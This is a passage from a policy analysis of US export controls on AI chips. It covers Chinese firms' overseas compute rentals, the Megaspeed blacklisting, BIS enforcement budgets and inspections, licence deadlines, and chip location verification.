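Chinese companies could also move work from Southeast Asia back to China, where they would have no trouble finding space. ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's 24 gigawatts of data center capacity, and developers are working on another 20 gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). A further 30 gigawatts have been announced. ByteDance's share is therefore nearly 5 gigawatts, more than 30 times what it plans to use in Kouvola.

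The difficulty is finding chips to put there. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese models, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform about 55% to 75% below the H100. Each therefore does between a quarter and just under half of an H100's work. To replace everything that Chinese companies rent abroad, they would need:

640,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 1.4 million chips

640,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.6 million chips

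This assumes that work divides perfectly among chips, but a larger number of weaker chips loses more time exchanging data. If each of the weaker chips drew as much power as an H100, together they would need 1.7 to 3.1 gigawatts of IT power. China could supply that from the projects under way, so its electricity can partly make up for weaker chips. Using the H100 for comparison also favors the weaker chips, since it dates from 2022 and Tencent wanted the newer GB300s.

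Grey-market prices suggest that some buyers don't consider Chinese chips an adequate replacement. Stan reports that an Nvidia B300 server costs up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen. At Epoch AI's hardware cost per kilowatt, an eight-chip B300 server drawing about 16 kilowatts would cost about $420,000. A buyer who pays eight times that much must either expect the Nvidia chips to do something Chinese ones can't or be unable to get enough Chinese ones. But $3.4 million is the top of the range, and part of it pays sellers for the legal risk.

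The supply of Chinese chips is limited because Huawei and Cambricon depend on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Garcia Herrero notes that AI companies must compete with makers of phone and car chips for SMIC's production lines. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan.

DIGITIMES, the trade publication that published Lee's article, reported in September that China plans to expand its AI computing sixfold in five years, or about 43% a year. Starting from roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, China would add about 860,000 in the first year, more than its companies rent abroad. But the plan came before the rule, and Chinese companies already had uses for that capacity, so China would have to exceed the plan to make up for lost rentals as well.

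Licensed American chips could fill the gap sooner. The Institute for Progress estimates that the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security could let up to a million H200-class chips into China. The H200 has about the same raw speed as the H100, so by that measure a million would exceed the 640,000 H100-equivalents rented abroad. But the American and Chinese governments would both have to cooperate. Garcia Herrero says Beijing faces a trade-off between relying less on American chips and having enough of them to keep up in training models.

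Third countries would lose Chinese companies as customers whichever chips those companies used at home. Global data center capacity could still increase if SMIC made more chips than it otherwise would have and other customers took over the Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia. In that case, American restrictions would not have reduced global capacity or the number of working chips in Malaysia, but they would have given China a stronger reason to build its own chip supply.

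### Chinese chips in third countries

Operators in Malaysia or Brazil could install Chinese chips instead of waiting for a licence, but they would get much less computing power. A hall with 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 83,000 H100s. If it were filled with chips that do 25% to 45% as much work for the same power, it would provide the equivalent of only 21,000 to 37,000 H100s. An operator with an empty building would still be better off with these chips than with none, especially if local customers need chips more for inference than for training.

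There is little evidence that Chinese companies are exporting AI chips in large quantities. China's total chip exports do not show this, because they consist mostly of ordinary chips. China's own shortage of AI chips also makes large exports less likely. The Chinese government might still spare chips for a few prominent projects, to win customers and show that countries have an alternative, but these would not replace Southeast Asia's supply of Nvidia chips.

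Buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips also face legal risk, as BIS warned in May 2025. US rules can apply to a Chinese chip if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. If the maker lacked a required licence, buyers and lenders who know this could be liable under General Prohibition 10. A bank that hesitates to lend to a site with Chinese tenants would have similar doubts about one with Ascend chips.

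The warning should work best on operators that still receive American chips, because they could lose that supply. An operator that has been refused licences by BIS has much less reason to avoid Huawei. If BIS refused most applications from Malaysian or Brazilian companies, it would therefore weaken the warning where Chinese suppliers are most likely to find customers.

China may also restrict this trade. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology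 would remain freely exportable.

The clusters matter most for Chinese chips abroad. Each chip is weaker, so a buyer needs more of them for the same job and depends more on the technology that makes thousands of chips work together. The draft lists technologies, so it might not cover a shipment of finished servers, but a supplier could need permission to share the designs and methods for running them as one system. If a customer in Kuala Lumpur chose Huawei to avoid American licensing, its project could then depend on approval from officials in Beijing.

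Chinese tenants could face controls from both Beijing and Washington. To run a restricted model on rented Nvidia chips in Johor, a company might need Beijing's permission to deploy the model, and its landlord might need Washington's permission for the chips. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, even though the final list has not taken effect. How much this slows them will depend on which models and cluster technologies stay on the list.

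## Enforcement records: cases, staff and costs

Private companies carry out much of the enforcement of US chip controls, so the BIS budget covers only part of the cost. BIS reviews licences and inspects some sites, but it relies on sellers and data center operators to find out who their customers are. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes these companies as being on the "front lines" of national security law.

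| Step | Who carries it out | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Chip sellers, chip factories, data center operators | The same companies, and their customers through higher prices |
| Licence review | BIS and other US departments | US taxpayers, and applicants while they wait |
| Inspections abroad | BIS staff, often with local officials | Taxpayers in both countries |
| Blacklisting | A committee of US departments | The listed firm, its suppliers and its landlords |
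| Prosecution | The Justice Department, with BIS agents | US taxpayers and the defendants |

The November 2026 rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters. Even an operator that relies on the exception for recommender systems must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In January, BIS set stricter conditions for chip sales to China. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

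### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power for training AI models. It was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. At Epoch AI's hardware cost, $12 billion would equip this much capacity:

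$12 billion ÷ $26 billion per gigawatt ≈ 460 megawatts of IT power

That is more than half of the estimated 0.8 gigawatts that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the $12 billion may include orders that Nvidia never filled, and Megaspeed may have had customers from other countries.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after it identified possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes reports this timeline from a joint statement by the two departments. Singapore is also investigating the company, Mustaffa reports.

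The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board soon reinstated him. Hours later, on 23 November, the Commerce Department posted its decision to blacklist Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

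BIS put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing doesn't say diversion occurred. A committee drawn from several departments made the decision and, unlike prosecutors, did not have to prove a crime.

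| Claim about the case | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The US government has a criminal investigation of Megaspeed | Confirmed by the Justice and Commerce departments |
| Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 | Stated by the two departments |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | Official judgment by BIS |
| A Megaspeed subsidiary ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor | Reported by the New York Times |
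| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Alleged, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Officials mishandled the investigation | Under review after a letter from House Democrats |

The House Democrats asked the Commerce Department to provide records by 1 December. They wanted to know whether Nvidia had contacted investigators, and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

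The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. In between, BIS did not formally warn other suppliers and landlords against dealing with Megaspeed. Faisal notes that Nvidia's directory still named Megaspeed as an official cloud partner at the time of the listing. Until then, a company that checked only public lists would have had no reason to refuse it as a customer.

Blacklisting can also take working chips out of use. If Megaspeed's landlords evict it, a Malaysian company that wants to buy the servers in Johor would need a five-country licence and would have to consider whether General Prohibition 10 makes the purchase unlawful. The chips could sit idle while lawyers work out their history, even during a worldwide shortage. The number of chips Megaspeed still holds is not public, so the possible loss can't be estimated.

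### Concluded and pending cases

Few of the completed cases concern AI chips. In the clearest one, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said that they and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At Epoch AI's hardware cost, $160 million would buy about 5,100 H100s.

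By comparison, Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025:

5,100 ÷ 660,000 ≈ 0.8%

The case equals 1.8% of Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling, or 0.3% of its high estimate. It would take many more cases of this size to account for the estimated total, though one case doesn't measure the whole enforcement effort.

The largest penalties have gone to well-known companies that sold other products:

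- In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales of more than 7 million drives to Huawei, worth about $1.1 billion.
- In 2026 BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS calls this its second-largest stand-alone penalty.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in a request for more money that penalties were "anemic" before the Trump administration (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because the Seagate penalty, still BIS's largest stand-alone penalty, dates from the Biden years.

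A much larger chip case is pending against three executives of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors have indicted them over billions of dollars' worth of servers that allegedly passed through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. BIS describes the case as the largest ever for semiconductor smuggling. Neither the quantity nor the route has been proved in court. Each $1 billion of servers would correspond to about 32,000 H100s, or six times the Hao Global case.

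Seagate and Applied Materials could pay large fines and needed to stay in business, but a firm set up for a few transactions may have no money left to collect by the time investigators find it. BIS can blacklist such a firm or seek prosecution of the people behind it, but that takes investigators more time for each chip recovered.

### Budget and staff

BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The budget covers all of the agency's work, from machine tools to investigations of imports. It equals roughly 0.6% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center, which is about $38 billion based on Epoch AI's figures.

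The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027. For 2026 it asked for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and BIS received $68 million less than requested.

| Resource | Earlier level | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | – | $235 million | $450 million |
| Funded positions | 585 (2024) | – | 1,077 |
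| Officers posted abroad | 12 (mid-2025) | 25 | more than 65 |
| Additional enforcement agents | – | – | 290 |

Mondaq describes the 1,077 positions as additions to the current staff. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes them as the new total, which is more plausible because BIS had only 585 positions in 2024 and the listed increases add up to a few hundred.

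GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had 403 funded positions in 2013. The number grew by 45% over the next 11 years, while the agency took on chip controls, new sanctions on Russia and a new office for communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. It is therefore hard to judge whether 1,077 positions would be too many or too few.

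The figures for staff abroad come from Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*, which puts the cost of the new agents and officers at $151.9 million. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). At that cost, BIS would need a penalty the size of Applied Materials' about every 20 months:

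$252 million ÷ $151.9 million a year ≈ 1.7 years

That is possible, but only one stand-alone BIS penalty has ever been larger. Fines also go to the Treasury, so BIS can't spend them on inspectors. If Lutnick's prediction guided the agents' work, they would have a reason to pursue rich companies before the small intermediaries that may move more chips.

### Inspecting data centers

BIS had 25 officers abroad in 2026 to cover the whole world. In November, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects were operating, according to a Business Times caption in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Richardson and colleagues found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, or 31 for each officer.

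Remote use of chips is harder to check than their physical presence. An officer who inspected two data centers a week for 40 weeks could visit all 55 Malaysian sites in a year and return to 25 of them. The visits would show whether chips were present and whether the building had enough power to run them, but much less about who was using the chips from another country. To check compliance with the remote-access requirement, an inspector needs contracts, ownership records and usage logs, and someone who can tell whether they are genuine.

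Officers also have other goods to inspect. BIS carried out a record number of checks on foreign buyers in 2023, but Kurland (2024) told the Senate that the "overwhelming majority" targeted Russian and Iranian evasion or exports that might reach China's military. Inspectors also depend on host governments for access. That year, BIS put 63 parties on its Unverified List, which names buyers whose details it could not confirm. Of these, 31 were in China and had failed to schedule timely checks.

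A surge in data center inspections would take staff away from other work unless Congress paid for more. Under the November rule, BIS can ask the operator for records as a condition of a licence, which costs the government less than sending an officer but gives the operator more work.

### Licence times and the February deadline

Licensing affects the supply of computing power more than prosecution does, because a finished data center can't install its chips until BIS decides on the license application. Under BIS's regulations, officials must resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days of registering it. Some delays, such as waiting for further information from the applicant, don't count toward the 90 days.

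Operators with large Chinese tenants must have a licence by 17 February 2027, exactly 90 days after the rule took effect. If an operator applied on 10 December, the 90-day review period could run until 10 March, three weeks too late. Only for an operator that applied on the first day would the full review period fit before the deadline. If BIS takes all the time its rules allow, most operators will have to suspend the service or risk their future chip supply, even if BIS later approves their applications.

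BIS could avoid this by deciding quickly or by extending the deadline. More agents would not help much. Sheppard Mullin says the 2027 request goes almost entirely to enforcement and offers little support for licensing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists 38 engineers who would help with licence decisions but would also serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases.

Companies may also find it harder to get answers from BIS. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, published by CSIS ten days before the rule took effect, found that BIS was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, which makes compliance more burdensome. The rule's unusual origin may make this worse, because the officials who must now explain terms such as "linked data centers" may not have chosen them. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

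The number of licences will depend more on transactions than on data centers. A 100-megawatt site might receive servers in ten batches from each of two makers. If each batch needed its own licence, the site would require 20 applications, but one licence can cover several deliveries to the same buyer. BIS estimates that the forms under its January rule on sales to China will take all applicants combined about 50 hours a year. For an operator with a few hundred business customers, just tracing who owns those customers could take that long.

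### Chips that report their location

Some members of Congress want exported chips to report where they are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way of verifying location, and its supporters were still pressing Congress to pass it in 2026. One approach times a signal between the chip and a trusted server. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the response time sets a limit on the distance:

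maximum distance = 200,000 kilometres per second × response time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds over fibre, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow response is harder to interpret because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

Ambiguous results like these are one reason for doubt. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, warned in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that companies would report many "false positives", each of which BIS would have to investigate. If the system monitored a million chips and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each year, BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms annually, perhaps 40 for each officer it now has abroad. Many would come from the same sites, which would reduce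 the work, but investigating them would still take time from stronger leads.

Dunlap also thought that manufacturers might need years to add such features, and that paperwork, inspections and better supply chain tracing were more realistic. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had since built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in, but a buyer who intends to divert chips has no reason to install it.

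Location checks also would not detect remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor is where the seller said it would be. The checks could help BIS distinguish smuggled chips from chips in storage or in uncounted data centers, which would improve both enforcement and estimates of capacity. BIS would still have to know who the tenants are to enforce the 12 million TPP threshold.

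### Help from host governments

Malaysia responded to the Megaspeed listing within a day. Its investment agency said it would notify every data center operator in the country and advise them not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed entities. According to Tan, the trade ministry promised to act against anyone who had broken the law and said Malaysia would not let itself be used to get around export controls.

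The instruction to operators is advice, so it doesn't by itself make serving Megaspeed a crime in Malaysia. It could still be effective, because an operator that ignores it risks its access to American chips and its relationship with the agency that handles its investment approvals. It also costs the US government very little, since Malaysian officials contact the operators and Malaysian companies lose the rent.

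Malaysia also corrected part of the listing. BIS had listed three of the seven entities under Malaysia, but the ministry said that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was neither a Malaysian company nor an operator or tenant there. The company is an Indonesian subsidiary. The mistake is small, but an operator in Jakarta searching the list by country could have missed the company. Local company registries can fill such gaps in US information if governments are willing to share them.

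Enforcement by host governments also has limits. The Malaysian ministry described its earlier visits to data centers occupied by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, as regular monitoring. Inspectors on such visits may confirm that a site follows Malaysian rules without asking whose workloads the chips are running. Malaysia also has a large data center industry to protect, and China and Singapore tied as its second-largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, at about 38 billion ringgit each.

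The US government has threatened trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion, but it has not explained how it will judge whether a country does so. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule does not set out the evidence for choosing each of the five countries. The rule also does not estimate how much diversion the licences will prevent that better enforcement of existing rules would not. Without this information, Malaysia can't know how much policing would get it off the list. Publishing a standard would take BIS little effort and give host governments a clearer reason to help.

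### The risk that the rule is traded away

BIS has already suspended one export rule during negotiations with China. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, as part of a trade truce, it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The suspended rule, like the November 2026 rule, was an interim final rule that had taken effect immediately.

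The Megaspeed listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025, according to a Reuters report that Faisal cites. The gap of about 13 months roughly coincides with the truce. Officials may have held back new listings to protect the talks, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

China has criticised the November rule as "economic coercion", so its negotiators have a reason to ask for changes before the truce ends on 10 January. The United States has shown that it will change access to chips for diplomatic or commercial reasons. It opened the way for H200 sales to China in return for a fee and, according to BIS, eased export controls for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. But a concession on remote access would be politically awkward so soon after the Megaspeed scandal, when both parties in Congress are calling for tighter rules.

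President Trump's statements point toward stricter limits. On 20 November he said his administration was keeping data centers out of other countries because China would take them all. EconoTimes reports that he promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put them there, but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

Uncertainty about whether a rule will last makes compliance more expensive. Suppose an operator could spend $10 million on a separate site for its Chinese customers, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the government will drop the rule by spring. The operator would waste the money if that happened, so it has a reason to wait. Turning the customers away costs less to reverse. A rule that companies expect to be temporary can therefore displace tenants without leading operators to build the separate sites they need to serve them legally. Breaking the rule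 in the meantime would still be risky, because suspending a rule doesn't normally excuse earlier violations.

### Whether a shortage has raised the cost

A shortage could raise enforcement costs by raising prices for diverted chips, increasing evasion, or adding to pressure for exemptions. The evidence on prices is weak because the ban itself creates a markup on smuggled chips. To isolate the effect of a shortage, researchers would need to compare markups under the same ban when chips were more and less scarce. Rental prices for B300 chips fell slightly in November, just as the rules became stricter, so the effects of the two changes on markups would be hard to separate.

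The criminal cases also don't show whether chip scarcity affects smuggling. The Hao Global shipments took place while AI chips were scarce, but AI chips have been scarce for most of the time that the controls have existed, so there is no comparable period of ample supply. A rise in prosecutions could also reflect more BIS agents rather than more smuggling.

BIS's spending is no better as a test of how the restrictions affect data center capacity. GAO found that about $58 million, or 60%, of the agency's funding increase over 12 years came in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS used that money mainly to enforce controls on Russia and to set up the communications technology office. The 2027 request relates more closely to AI chips, since the Commerce Department cites diversion of semiconductors to China. But the department would probably have made a similar request even if data centers had been plentiful,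 because its stated concern is who gets the chips.

The exemptions in the November rule also have other explanations. BIS gave a security reason for exempting recommender systems, and American companies would have wanted their own exemption whether or not chips were scarce. The January rule, however, requires exporters to certify that sales to China don't delay American orders, which comes directly from concern about shortages and would serve little purpose if chips were plentiful. This requirement adds administrative work only for sales to China, and BIS hasn't estimated its cost separately.

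Delays could cost much more. Under the assumptions used earlier for Malaysia, a developer with a finished 100-megawatt building loses about $48 million in financing costs while waiting six months for chips. Five such delays would cost $240 million, slightly more than BIS's 2026 budget. If powered space is the scarce input, the world also loses the computing those buildings would have supplied. BIS has just begun to receive applications under the new rule, so it could still prevent most of that loss by hiring enough licensing staff.
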